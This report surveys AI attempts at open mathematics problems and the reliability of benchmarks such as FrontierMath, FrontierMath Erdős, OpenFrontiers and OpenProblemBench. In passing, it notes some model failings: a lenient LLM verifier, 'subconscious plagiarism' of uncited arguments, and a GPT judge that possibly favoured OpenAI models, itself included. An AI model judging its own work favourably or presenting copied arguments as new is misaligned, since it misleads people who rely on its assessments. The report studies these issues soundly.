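Two months later, a team led by Google DeepMind ran an agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then marked open (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). Aletheia is built on Google's Gemini Deep Think and writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language. A verifier, which uses the same language model, checks the proofs.

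The verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the problem's area, quickly narrowed these to 27 serious candidates, which experts then examined closely. Twelve of the 212 could not be graded, in some cases because the question was open-ended. The breakdown of the other 200 below includes a correction that Feng and colleagues made in February 2026.

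| Outcome | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős did not mean | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, with a solution already available elsewhere | 9 | 4.5% |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 | 2% |

Experts did not read the 488 answers that the verifier rejected, so some of those may be correct proofs. The verifier was too lenient, since more than two-thirds of the gradable answers it passed were wrong. Anyone who had used it as an LLM judge would have reported a success rate of about 30% on open problems.

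Of the 63 correct answers, 50 addressed an unintended reading of the question, which often made it trivial. Perfect proof checking would not have solved this problem. The misreadings usually occurred because Feng and colleagues had not given Aletheia the definitions Bloom uses on his site. "Convolution", for instance, can mean two different operations, and Aletheia sometimes chose the wrong one. A statement that is clear on the website may therefore be ambiguous when software copies it without the site's conventions.

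In other cases the error was in the source. Aletheia gave a correct and non-trivial solution to Problem 75 as stated on the site, which had copied the problem accurately from a paper by Erdős. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper.

The same run could therefore produce very different scores. Counting every correct proof gives 63 out of 700, or 9%. Counting only answers to the intended questions gives 1.9%, and counting only those that also appear new gives 0.6%. Formal verification could not have determined which proofs answered the intended questions or which answers were new.

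### Nine solutions that already existed

Nine of the thirteen meaningful answers were already known. Aletheia itself found five of those solutions in the literature. For the other four, it produced an argument, and people later discovered an earlier one.

Problem 397 concerns the numbers 2, 6, 20, 70 and so on, where the mth number is the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. The question is whether only finitely many pairs of collections of these numbers, with no number in common, have the same product. The answer is no, because there is an infinite family of such pairs. For any whole number k from 3 upwards, the numbers at positions k, 2k − 2 and 8k² − 8k + 2 have the same product as those at positions k − 1, 2k and 8k² − 8k + 1. When k = 3, for example, the 3rd, 4th and 50th numbers have the same product as the 2nd, 6th and 49th.

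Aletheia found this family, and GPT-5.2 Pro with the prover Aristotle found it independently. It then turned out to be essentially the answer to a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a question that one poster on an olympiad forum had called "too easy".

Other solutions were just as hard to find. A 1981 paper answers Problem 1089 in a remark, but its authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. The solution to Problem 333 follows immediately from a theorem that Erdős and Donald Newman published in 1977, before Erdős posed the problem.

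Feng and colleagues spent longer checking novelty than checking the proofs. At one stage they believed they had nine new solutions, but by the time they posted their paper they had five. Wouter van Doorn then noticed that the part of Problem 935 that Aletheia had solved was almost identical to a question in Problem 367. He had posted the same construction in a comment on that problem's page on Bloom's site in November 2025, about two weeks before the run, so the solution was not new. Aletheia probably found the argument independently, because its logs contain no visit to the page and the comment was too recent to be in the training data.

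Logs are not enough to settle every case of this kind. Feng and colleagues suspect that Aletheia's answer to Problem 1089 came indirectly from its training data. They call this "subconscious plagiarism", meaning that a model reproduces an argument from its training without citing or opening the source.

### Obscurity and difficulty

The four apparently new results are modest. One, on Problem 652, follows directly from existing theorems, and two others each settle only part of a problem. Feng and colleagues single out the fourth, on Problem 1051, as slightly non-trivial. It shows that if whole numbers a₁ < a₂ < a₃ < … grow fast enough, the sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + … is irrational. Mathematicians later generalised this result in a research paper, with further help from Aletheia. The team's experts judged that none of the new solutions would have been enough for a paper by itself.

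Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems they resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult, and that the right expert could easily have resolved any of them. They think it plausible that people had already found the solutions that still seem new but never bothered to publish them.

This is convincing for the 13 problems but gives little evidence about the other 687. An AI system that can solve only easy problems will find the easy ones on a list, and its successes will look obscure no matter how hard the rest are. In May 2026, five months after the Aletheia run, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem on the same list. According to Quanta Magazine, the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.

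The study shows why a low score on such a list is especially hard to interpret. If only 2% of the labels are out of date and a model solves 3% of the problems, the mislabelled ones could account for most of its successes, because they include problems that someone has already managed to solve and whose solutions the model may have seen. Interpreting the score therefore requires knowing how many of the problems the model solved were mislabelled, not just how accurate the labels are overall. In this study, nine of the thirteen solved problems were mislabelled.

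### The 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom had criticised the use of his list as a benchmark. He and Adamczewski tried to make a better one with FrontierMath Erdős, released in September 2026. They say a problem qualified only if its solution, had a human found it, would merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. Bloom also tried to avoid problems whose solution would immediately settle another on the list.

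Some of the original questions were vague or had several versions. For these, Bloom picked the version that best captured the spirit of the problem, usually the hardest. Feng and colleagues had to work out the intended meaning after their system had already produced a "solution" to an easy reading.

Each item is a Lean statement that a model can prove or disprove. Fifty come from Formal Conjectures, and AI wrote the other 18, which Bloom reviewed. A few of the 68 may still misstate the original problems, since reviewers had missed errors elsewhere in Formal Conjectures. But Epoch AI had five models attempt every item, and none found the easy solutions that usually expose a trivial misformalisation.

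The 68 items cover 65 problems. One of these, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7 (unless the usual axioms leave it undecided), and the benchmark has one item for each value. A proof that the answer is 5 would settle all three items and raise a model's score by more than four percentage points.

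### A score of 3%

Each model got one attempt per item, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

Astra also disproved Problem 1 in that run, but the solution did not count because it went over budget. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom had tracked its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. The real prices were about twice as high, which put the cost of the solution at $405. With a slightly larger budget, the score would have been 4%.

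They then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets or a different agent set-up. Over all attempts, it solved five problems.

| Problem | Question | Answer | Solved in | Cheapest solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of n positive whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least some fixed multiple of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 |
| 74 | Can a graph need infinitely many colours if deleting f(n) edges makes any n-vertex part two-colourable, however slowly f grows? | No | 6 of 6 | $47 |
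| 126 | Among n whole numbers, do the sums of pairs always have far more than log n different prime factors? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | Does a graph with n vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contain every tree with k vertices, for k up to n? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | For every fraction α from 1 to just below 2, is there a two-colourable graph G such that n-vertex graphs without G can have about n^α edges but no more? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

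Astra solved Problems 74 and 126 in all ten tries, each time for less than $300. This is much stronger evidence that Astra is better than the other models than a single run in which it solved two problems and they solved none. The repeated attempts also suggest that spending more would not have raised the score much. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the unsolved items all failed, and the whole effort cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

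Problem 1 concerns sets of n positive integers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. In 1931 Erdős, who called this perhaps his first serious problem, conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra refuted the conjecture by proving that the fraction can be made as small as one likes. The best earlier construction had reached about 0.22 × 2ⁿ.

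### What expert selection changed

Aletheia gave meaningful answers to 1.9% of its problems, and Astra solved 2.9% of the FrontierMath Erdős items. The percentages are close, but most of Aletheia's answers were already known and the rest were minor, while either of Astra's two solutions would meet Bloom's standard for a good journal. The scores mean different things mostly because of the problems Bloom chose. The rest of the difference comes from Lean, which spared experts from checking hundreds of written proofs for mistakes.

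A problem selected for a curated list can still have a simple solution. Problem 548, known as the Erdős–Sós conjecture, dates from 1962, and Bloom and Adamczewski describe Astra's proof as surprisingly short and elegant. It counts certain orderings of a graph's vertices in two ways and compares the totals. Mathematicians had spent decades proving special cases, so Astra found a short argument that they had missed. On an unselected list, a proof this short might instead suggest that nobody had tried the problem.

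The "open" label is also more reliable for well-studied problems, because many specialists are likely to know about any solution. Adamczewski and Bloom state that no proof of any of the 68 was known in August 2026. A forgotten solution is still possible, but much less likely than for a question that Erdős mentioned once.

The selection also has drawbacks. It reflects one mathematician's taste, as Bloom readily admits. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, in which all sums of two members are different, so one new idea might settle several of them. Bloom also estimated that AI had already solved three to five Erdős problems of this quality by August 2026, and none of those could be included. Every problem on the list was therefore one that earlier AI systems had failed to solve or had not attempted, which pushed the first scores towards zero.

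### Seventeen solved by the end of October

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, a quarter of the set, according to the benchmark page of Adamczewski and Bloom's project. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 problems that OpenAI reported fully or partly solving in that release, out of about 4,000 it had given its model.

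The 17 solved problems include results from Epoch AI's extra attempts and from outsiders, with no common budget and no limit of one attempt per problem, so they are not a score of 25%. But they show that the 3% was a poor guide to how long the problems would stay open. It measured what one model could solve and formalise in a single attempt for $300, and other systems soon did far more under other conditions.

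For now, the published solutions do not affect the test. Among the models Epoch AI had evaluated by 29 October, the most recent training data ended in June, before the first of the 68 problems was solved. For later models, Epoch AI plans to exclude problems solved before a model's training data ends and to compare all models on the rest. If the 17 were excluded, 51 problems would remain, and neither of Astra's two scored successes would count in the comparison.

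Bloom's site may take time to list new solutions. It listed 565 problems as solved at the beginning of September. By 17 October, eleven days after OpenAI's release, the total in the database had risen by only 11. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had counted more than 11 solutions among the 68 selected problems alone.

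## OpenFrontiers and problems solved after they were collected

People and AI systems solved a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős within two months of its release. OpenFrontiers, a collection and benchmark published in October 2026 by three researchers at the University of Illinois, is designed to account for problems being solved after they are collected. Yao and colleagues date every status label, use recently solved problems as test items, and exclude items on which a given model may already have an advantage.

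### What "open" means in the corpus

The collection has 12,151 records from 62 sources, and 93% of them are in mathematics. Three sources supply about 85% of the records: TheoremDB, a public workspace for machine mathematics; the workshop problem lists of the American Institute of Mathematics; and ICM Conjectures, a collection from the proceedings of the International Congress of Mathematicians. Yao and colleagues did not merge duplicates, so a famous conjecture can have several records.

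OpenFrontiers labels 6,162 records open (50.7%) and 5,591 unassessed (46.0%). Most of the unassessed problems come from the American Institute of Mathematics, whose workshop lists record what the participants could not answer when they met. Often nobody updates these lists afterwards, so calling such a problem open in 2026 means claiming that nothing published since the workshop has solved it.

Yao and colleagues did not check the problems they label open either. The label means only that the source described the problem as open on a stated date. TheoremDB, ICM Conjectures and Bloom's Erdős site supply 95% of the open labels, so the labels' reliability depends almost entirely on how current those three sources are. The record for Erdős Problem 7 gives its status as of 8 September 2026, so later users know to search for papers published after that date.

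One small source received a closer audit, in which two reviewers checked 118 open-problem papers from the Conference on Learning Theory. Of the 30 resulting records, 14 are open problems and 16 are partly solved. In the whole corpus, only 2.9% of records are labeled "partly solved". Learning theory may be unusually active, but partial progress is probably much more common in the other sources than their labels indicate.

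### How the 200 benchmark items were made

The benchmark has 200 problems with Lean statements, of which 110 were solved during 2026 and 90 were still open when Yao and colleagues checked. Recently solved problems have an advantage over open ones as test items because they are known to be solvable.

AI agents did most of the searching. They looked for problems whose status had changed between versions of a list, and for solutions in new preprints and in releases by AI companies. The search produced 291 leads, of which 230 were eligible after a first pass. A problem could enter the benchmark only if it had been public before its solution, the agents found no earlier solution, and the solution answered the question exactly as posed. For example, a proof for all sufficiently large n does not count if the question was about every n.

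The evidence for the solutions varies. For 85 of the 110 problems, Yao and colleagues either compiled a complete Lean proof or recomputed a finite object, such as a counterexample, that settles the question. Another 21 have solutions that were accepted by the problem list, reported in a publication or supported by an independent proof, but Yao and colleagues did not verify them. The last four solutions are claims awaiting verification. So for 25 problems, or 23%, the label "solved" relies on what other people reported, as most "open" labels do.

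Of the 200 Lean statements, 93 come word for word from Formal Conjectures, 47 are adaptations and 60 are new. Two AI agents reviewed each one. The first compared it clause by clause with the source, and the second looked for loopholes that would make the statement easy to prove or refute. They asked for repairs to 22 statements. After the repairs, both agents passed 139 of the 200 without reservation and found only minor problems in the rest. Lean's standard automatic tactics could neither prove nor refute any of the 200.

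A further review, in which the reviewer tried to overturn each new item, led to five rejections. One was Vaught's conjecture, which says roughly that a theory has either countably many countable models or as many as there are real numbers. The Lean version was about sizes of infinite sets, and a reviewer needs to know logic well to spot that it becomes trivial under the continuum hypothesis, which rules out any size between those two.

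It is harder to say how much the agents missed, because Yao and colleagues report no sample that mathematicians rechecked. Even the human reviewers of Formal Conjectures missed errors. The best reassurance is that for 50 solved items, a public proof or a recomputed certificate settles the benchmark's own Lean statement. Those statements cannot be false, though they could still be weaker than the original question.

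### What a second review changed

An earlier version of the benchmark had 90 items, 60 solved and 30 open. When Yao and colleagues reviewed it again, they removed two of the solved items, both from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running list of problems in group theory. One already had an answer in the literature. The other had a faulty solution from a preprint that constructed a group. They found that this group had a non-inner automorphism, a kind of symmetry whose existence refuted the preprint's claim.

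Four open items moved to the solved set because they were solved in 2026. One asks whether the sum 1 + 1/2⁵ + 1/3⁵ + … is irrational. Another, the Beck–Fiala conjecture, is about how evenly one can split the members of overlapping sets into two groups.

Four out of 30 is 13%, a much higher rate than the two errors among 60 solved items. An open problem can be solved after it is collected, so a benchmark of open problems needs repeated checks even if its first version has no errors.

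### Seven agents, with and without the web

For their experiment, Yao and colleagues chose 50 items with reliable statements, including 40 solved problems and 10 open ones. All 40 solved problems have a Lean proof or an exact certificate. Seven AI agents attempted each item once under each of three conditions, with three hours per attempt. An item counted as solved only if two independent Lean checkers accepted the proof.

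In the closed-book condition, the agents had Lean and Python but could not look anything up. In the second condition, they could search a frozen archive of papers, encyclopedia articles and forum posts from before 6 January 2026, about a week before the earliest solution to any of the 40 problems. In the third, they could use the live web.

Yao and colleagues also ran everything twice, because several agents stopped early. In the first run, each agent could stop at any time. In the second, the test software kept resuming the session and reminding the agent how much time was left. The table gives the number solved out of 40 in the first and second runs. The last column covers the second closed-book run and leaves out items that Yao and colleagues consider unfair for that model.

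| Model | Closed-book | Frozen archive | Live web | Closed-book, fair items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2, then 7 | 2, then 5 | 15, then 27 | 4 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0, then 4 | 1, then 3 | 6, then 24 | 3 of 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 2, then 3 | 2, then 2 | 15, then 15 | 3 of 33 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3, then 3 | 3, then 3 | 13, then 15 | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 4, then 16 | 2 of 15 |
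| GLM-5.3 | 2, then 0 | 2, then 2 | 15, then 13 | 0 of 16 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 1, then 2 | 0 of 19 |

With the live web, the best agent solved 27 problems instead of 7. The agents had mostly found existing solutions online. In 167 of the 181 successful live-web attempts, the agent had opened a page that contained or linked to a known solution, often with a Lean proof it could adapt. Erdős Problem 152, for example, has had a public Lean proof since April 2026. Agents solved it in none of 28 attempts without the live web and in 11 of 14 attempts with it. In each of those 11, the agent had first opened the problem's page or its discussion thread, which links to the proof.

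Web access raised scores because solutions were online, rather than by giving agents useful background such as definitions and related theorems. The frozen archive helps to separate these two explanations. Across both runs, the seven agents together solved 28 items closed-book and 25 with the archive, so background reading made no visible difference.

The closed-book scores are low, and most of the successes come from a few easy problems. Without the live web, the agents succeeded 53 times on eight of the 40 problems, and three of those eight account for 44 of the successes. People had solved these three with short constructions, and no other problems in the set had a middling importance rating. The agents solved only one of the 21 problems with the highest rating, and only once. That problem was a conjecture about free groups that a single finite certificate settles.

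The first run underestimates some models, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically stopped after about 20 seconds of the three hours allowed. Repeated prompting raised its closed-book result from 0 to 4, though most of its sessions ended with the agent reporting that it could make no further progress. GLM-5.3 fell from 2 to 0, which shows how much results can vary with one attempt per item. The experiment also did not include GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model on FrontierMath Erdős, so 7 out of 40 is not the limit of what AI could do that autumn.

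In three of the live-web runs, both checkers accepted a proof of one of the ten items labelled open. Yao and colleagues report that no agent solved an open problem that had no published solution. At least one of the ten must therefore have had a published solution by the time the agents attempted it, although Yao and colleagues rechecked the status of all 50 items during the evaluation.

### Why a late solution date is not enough

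The usual protection against contamination is to test a model only on problems solved after its training data ends. Yao and colleagues argue that this fails when the model's own developer produced the solution.

Suppose an unreleased OpenAI model proves a theorem in July, and OpenAI publishes the proof in September. The published dates would make the problem a fair test for an OpenAI model whose training data ends in June, but that cutoff covers public text. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI also trained the model on proofs by its other models, or when those proofs were written. Even if it did not, the two models probably share much of their training, and the problem is in the benchmark only because one of them could solve it, so success by the other would be weak evidence of rediscovery.

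The published solutions to 55 of the 110 solved problems credit an AI system with the key mathematics, and 46 of those name OpenAI's models. For each model, Yao and colleagues therefore exclude the problems that its developer's systems solved and any with a solution dated before the model's training ended.

The exclusions make the models hard to compare. OpenAI's models are scored on 15 of the 40 solved items and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 30. Both sets include the three easy problems, which make up a fifth of the items for OpenAI's models and a tenth for Sonnet. GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher, with 4 out of 15 against Sonnet's 3 out of 30, but the 95% intervals, about 8–55% and 2–27%, overlap widely.

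Recently solved problems also expire quickly as test items. Yao and colleagues cautiously treat each model's release date as the end of its training. Among four models whose developers solved none of the 40 problems, Kimi K3 (released on 13 June) has 33 fair items, Qwen3.8-27B (5 August) has 19, GLM-5.3 (25 August) has 16, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (10 September) has 5. The usable part of the set shrank by 85% in three months. The benchmark can recover only if new solutions keep arriving and many of them come from people or from companies whose models are not being tested.

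Much of the argument for a solution can also be public before the solution date. One of the 40 problems asks whether every group is sofic, meaning that simpler groups can approximate it in a certain way. OpenAI announced a negative answer in August 2026. It was one of ten results on problems where, according to OpenAI, the main result had seen no progress for at least a decade. Howlett, in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, reports that the key step combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019, and that OpenAI later changed its wording. A mathematician who co-wrote both papers still called the result creative. A model tested on a benchmark problem may therefore know most of the ingredients of a solution even if it has never seen the solution itself.

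### OpenAI's release of 6 October

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 papers with results on 372 problems, all by an unreleased internal model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech and colleagues summarise the repository's figures as of 10 October. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) as fully solved and reported special cases for another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%.

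OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October it had also repaired 14 proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Three withdrawals is very few, but mathematicians had had only four days to read the papers. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a warning in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Changing 372 benchmark labels to "solved" on the day of the release would therefore have been too hasty, even though most of those problems were no longer open.

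The success rate also needs care because, like a benchmark score, it applies to one list of problems under one computing budget. The model produced full or partial results on 9% of the problems it was given, and fully solved about 6%. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. A newer model is unlikely to be five times worse, so the difference probably comes from the problems or the computing time. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, whereas some earlier results involved far larger efforts.

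At that price, a company can run its model on whole lists of problems and publish the successes together, so many "open" labels can become outdated at once. The effect on a benchmark depends on which problems it contains. Even if all 234 full solutions answered separate records that OpenFrontiers labels open, they would account for less than 4% of the 6,162, though duplicate records could raise the share somewhat. But Leech and colleagues report that the results cover 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. A benchmark built from those 500 problems could have lost up to 18% of its items in a day, although the ranking depends on the AI systems' judgment and some of the 90 may be only partly solved.

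The most important problems can be solved soonest after they are collected because AI companies choose them as targets, although the labels of well-known problems are otherwise more reliable.

Papers in the release seem to have solved at least two of the 90 open items in OpenFrontiers. One concerns Borsuk's conjecture, that any bounded set in n-dimensional space can be cut into n + 1 pieces of smaller diameter, for dimensions 4 to 62. The other is whether block sensitivity, a measure of a yes-or-no function's complexity, can grow faster than the square of another measure, sensitivity. The catalogue in *OpenAI Math Collection*, dated 7 October, includes papers titled "Borsuk's conjecture fails in dimension nine" and "A superquadratic separation of sensitivity and block sensitivity". Judging by the titles, these settle both questions, if the Borsuk item treats all the dimensions as a single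 question. The Borsuk problem is also one of the ten open items in the access experiment, so this paper may be what the web-enabled agents found.

The same catalogue includes a proof that five colours are not enough in the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which rules out one of the three answers that FrontierMath Erdős lists as separate items.

### OpenProblemBench and its literature check

OpenFrontiers copies status labels from its sources. For *OpenProblemBench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead looked for later solutions to each problem before accepting it. They took candidates from the Large Knowledge Model, a system that extracts information from scientific papers. After reviewing the source papers and the later literature, they kept 82 problems, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. The problems range from Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 to a question from a paper first posted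 in 2025.

Li and colleagues conclude only that the review did not identify a complete solution at the time of curation. This is a stronger basis for calling a problem "open" than a source's own claim, because somebody has at least looked for a solution. The review also takes much more work, which helps to explain why their benchmark has 82 problems and OpenFrontiers has over 12,000. It cannot account for solutions that appear afterwards.

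The grading is less reliable than in OpenFrontiers, because the answers are written arguments and four language models grade them without a reference solution. Seven models each had up to 12 hours per problem and no web access. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, with 14.0% of its answers judged to be full solutions. The other models averaged between 2.4% and 7.0%. The judges disagreed about Astra's answers, with two accepting nine and another accepting 15.

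The judge that accepted 15 was GPT-5.6 Sol, also an OpenAI model. Of the four judges, it gave the highest marks to both OpenAI models, including itself, and the lowest to the other five models. For example, it accepted only one of GLM-5.3's solutions, while the other judges accepted five or six. GPT-5.6 Sol may favour a familiar style of argument, or it may be the most capable judge, better than the other three at both following difficult proofs and finding errors. Experts would have to read the disputed solutions to tell which explanation is right.

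Li and colleagues also ran a comparison that bears on whether the 82 problems were really open. They gave Qwen3.8-Max the full set twice in the same agent software, once offline and once with web access. It was judged to have solved five problems each time, though not the same five. Web access increased the number with substantial partial progress from 59 to 68. If solutions to many of the problems had been published, web access should also have raised the number solved, as it did sharply for most agents in OpenFrontiers.

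This is encouraging but limited evidence. The comparison can only reveal solutions that the model is able to find, and Qwen3.8-27B, from the same family, managed only one or two of the 40 problems in OpenFrontiers with the live web. A model that is better at searching, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, would provide a better test. The comparison is cheap, needs no experts, and could be run on any collection of supposedly open problems, even one as large as ResearchMath-14K. A jump in the score when the model gets web access would suggest that some of the labels are out of date.

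## FrontierMath and the errors in 42% of its expert-written problems

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote every problem specifically for the test, and other mathematicians reviewed each one. This makes it a natural comparison for ResearchMath-14K, ArXivMath and OpenFrontiers, where software gathered most of the problems. FrontierMath seemed to contain few mistakes for eighteen months, but then Epoch AI found errors in 147 of its 350 problems.

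### How mathematicians wrote the problems

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes a set of problems written with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, Fields medallists and International Mathematical Olympiad question writers. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, so that no model could have read its solution. A program had to be able to check the answer, which could be a whole number, a matrix or a formula, for example. Anyone who skipped the mathematics had to have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer, so many of the answers are very large numbers.

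In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a model can run Python code while it works. It then submits a short function that returns its answer, and it gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise, regardless of its reasoning.

Most FrontierMath problems are below research level. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student, and only Tier 4 is research-level. The original version had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4, which dates from July 2025. Professors and postdocs designed the Tier 4 problems as short research projects. Epoch AI wrote that some might remain "unsolved by AI for decades", as quoted in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), a paper on a Google system of AI agents.

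OpenAI funded the benchmark and can see much of it. Epoch AI admits in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many contributors did not know an AI company was sponsoring the work. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems with their solutions.

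This access does not seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro. On Tiers 1–3 it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI held and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4 it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the rest. Epoch AI considers neither difference statistically significant, and leaked solutions should have raised the score on OpenAI's problems in both cases.

### From one problem in twenty to 42%

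Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Besiroglu and colleagues then arranged second reviews of a random sample and found that about one in twenty problems had an error that needed correcting. They compared this rate with those of other major benchmarks, such as ImageNet. They also planned to extend the reviews and a scheme that rewards people for finding errors.

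A year later, the estimate had hardly changed. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) estimates that 7% of the problems had errors at the original release. By 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, but it assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review, still in progress, had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid, and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. It released version 2 on 12 June. The table uses the counts in the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

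| | Before | Corrected | Removed | Left | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

Tier 4 had a slightly lower share of errors than the lower tiers, but its faulty problems were much harder to fix. Epoch AI removed seven of the 19, compared with five of 128 in the lower tiers. This may be because the more advanced a problem is, the harder it is to find someone who can work out the correct answer.

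The changelog counts problems but does not sort the errors by type. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter that announced version 2, describes them as "small but critical errors". The October 2025 estimate covered fatal ambiguities in the statement, mistakes in the reference answer and faults in the checking program, but gave no separate figure for each.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives more detail about three earlier corrections. In January 2026 Epoch AI discovered that the checking program for one Tier 4 problem was faulty. After regrading, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2 got credit for the problem. Epoch AI also corrected the faulty statement of a second Tier 4 problem and reran the problem on every model that had scored above 10%. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected version.

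The third mistake was in one of the ten public sample problems from Tiers 1–3. The problem as written differed from the one its author had intended. Several models had answered 281,718,171,540, which was correct for the written version. The sample had been public for almost a year, since February 2025.

### Why the errors lasted

Few people can check such problems. A typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and some of the hardest take weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist quoted by Besiroglu and colleagues, said that the questions he looked at were outside his area and that he had no idea how to solve them. A reviewer in that position can follow the author's solution line by line but will struggle to produce an independent one, and so is quite likely to accept any hidden assumption that misled the author.

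The format also makes the problems vulnerable to small errors. Each FrontierMath problem ends in one exact value, so a slip anywhere in a long calculation makes the answer wrong, whereas a theorem in a research paper often still holds if a constant is wrong. The rule against guessable answers probably adds to the risk, since a twelve-digit number usually takes more steps to compute than a yes-or-no answer.

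At first, the models' results could not reveal the mistakes either. In November 2024, none of the six models that Besiroglu and colleagues tested solved more than 2% of the problems. When a model fails on nearly every problem, its failures don't show which problems have wrong reference answers and which are just hard.

These errors misled Epoch AI as late as October 2025. It pooled well over a hundred runs by various models and found that they had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once. To test whether the models had just been unlucky on the other 125, it gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten of them. All 1,000 attempts failed. After allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, Epoch AI concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the time.

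The audit, however, suggests that more than half of the ten problems in the experiment were probably faulty, and that GPT-5 may have solved some of them correctly dozens of times. If about a third of the 290 problems had fatal errors, that is nearly 100 problems, and most of them must have been among the 125 that no model had solved.

Once models can solve most of the sound problems, their answers can help experts find the flawed ones. If two models agree with each other but not with the reference answer, either the reference answer is wrong or the models have made the same mistake, and an expert can check which. Two models are very unlikely to arrive at the same twelve-digit number by chance, so the rule against guessable answers, which was meant to protect the scores, also makes this check unusually reliable.

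Secrecy may have delayed the discovery too. Epoch AI keeps all but twelve of the problems private to keep solutions out of training data, so few outsiders can find errors. Formal Conjectures is public, and outsiders have found some of its errors. But public problems still need people to check them, as the faulty sample problem shows.

### Scores before and after the corrections

Epoch AI reports that all models scored higher on version 2, but their rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 ranked first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

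GPT-5 Pro, an older model, solved six of the 48 Tier 4 problems (13%) in the old version in 2025, and the January correction gave it one more. On the new version it solved eight of 41 (19.5%), according to *FrontierMath Tier 4* on LLM Reference, a website that republishes Epoch AI's data. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI ran the first test by hand in a web app with a search tool.

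Stronger models probably had more to gain from the corrections, because a wrong reference answer lowers a model's score only if the model could have solved the problem.

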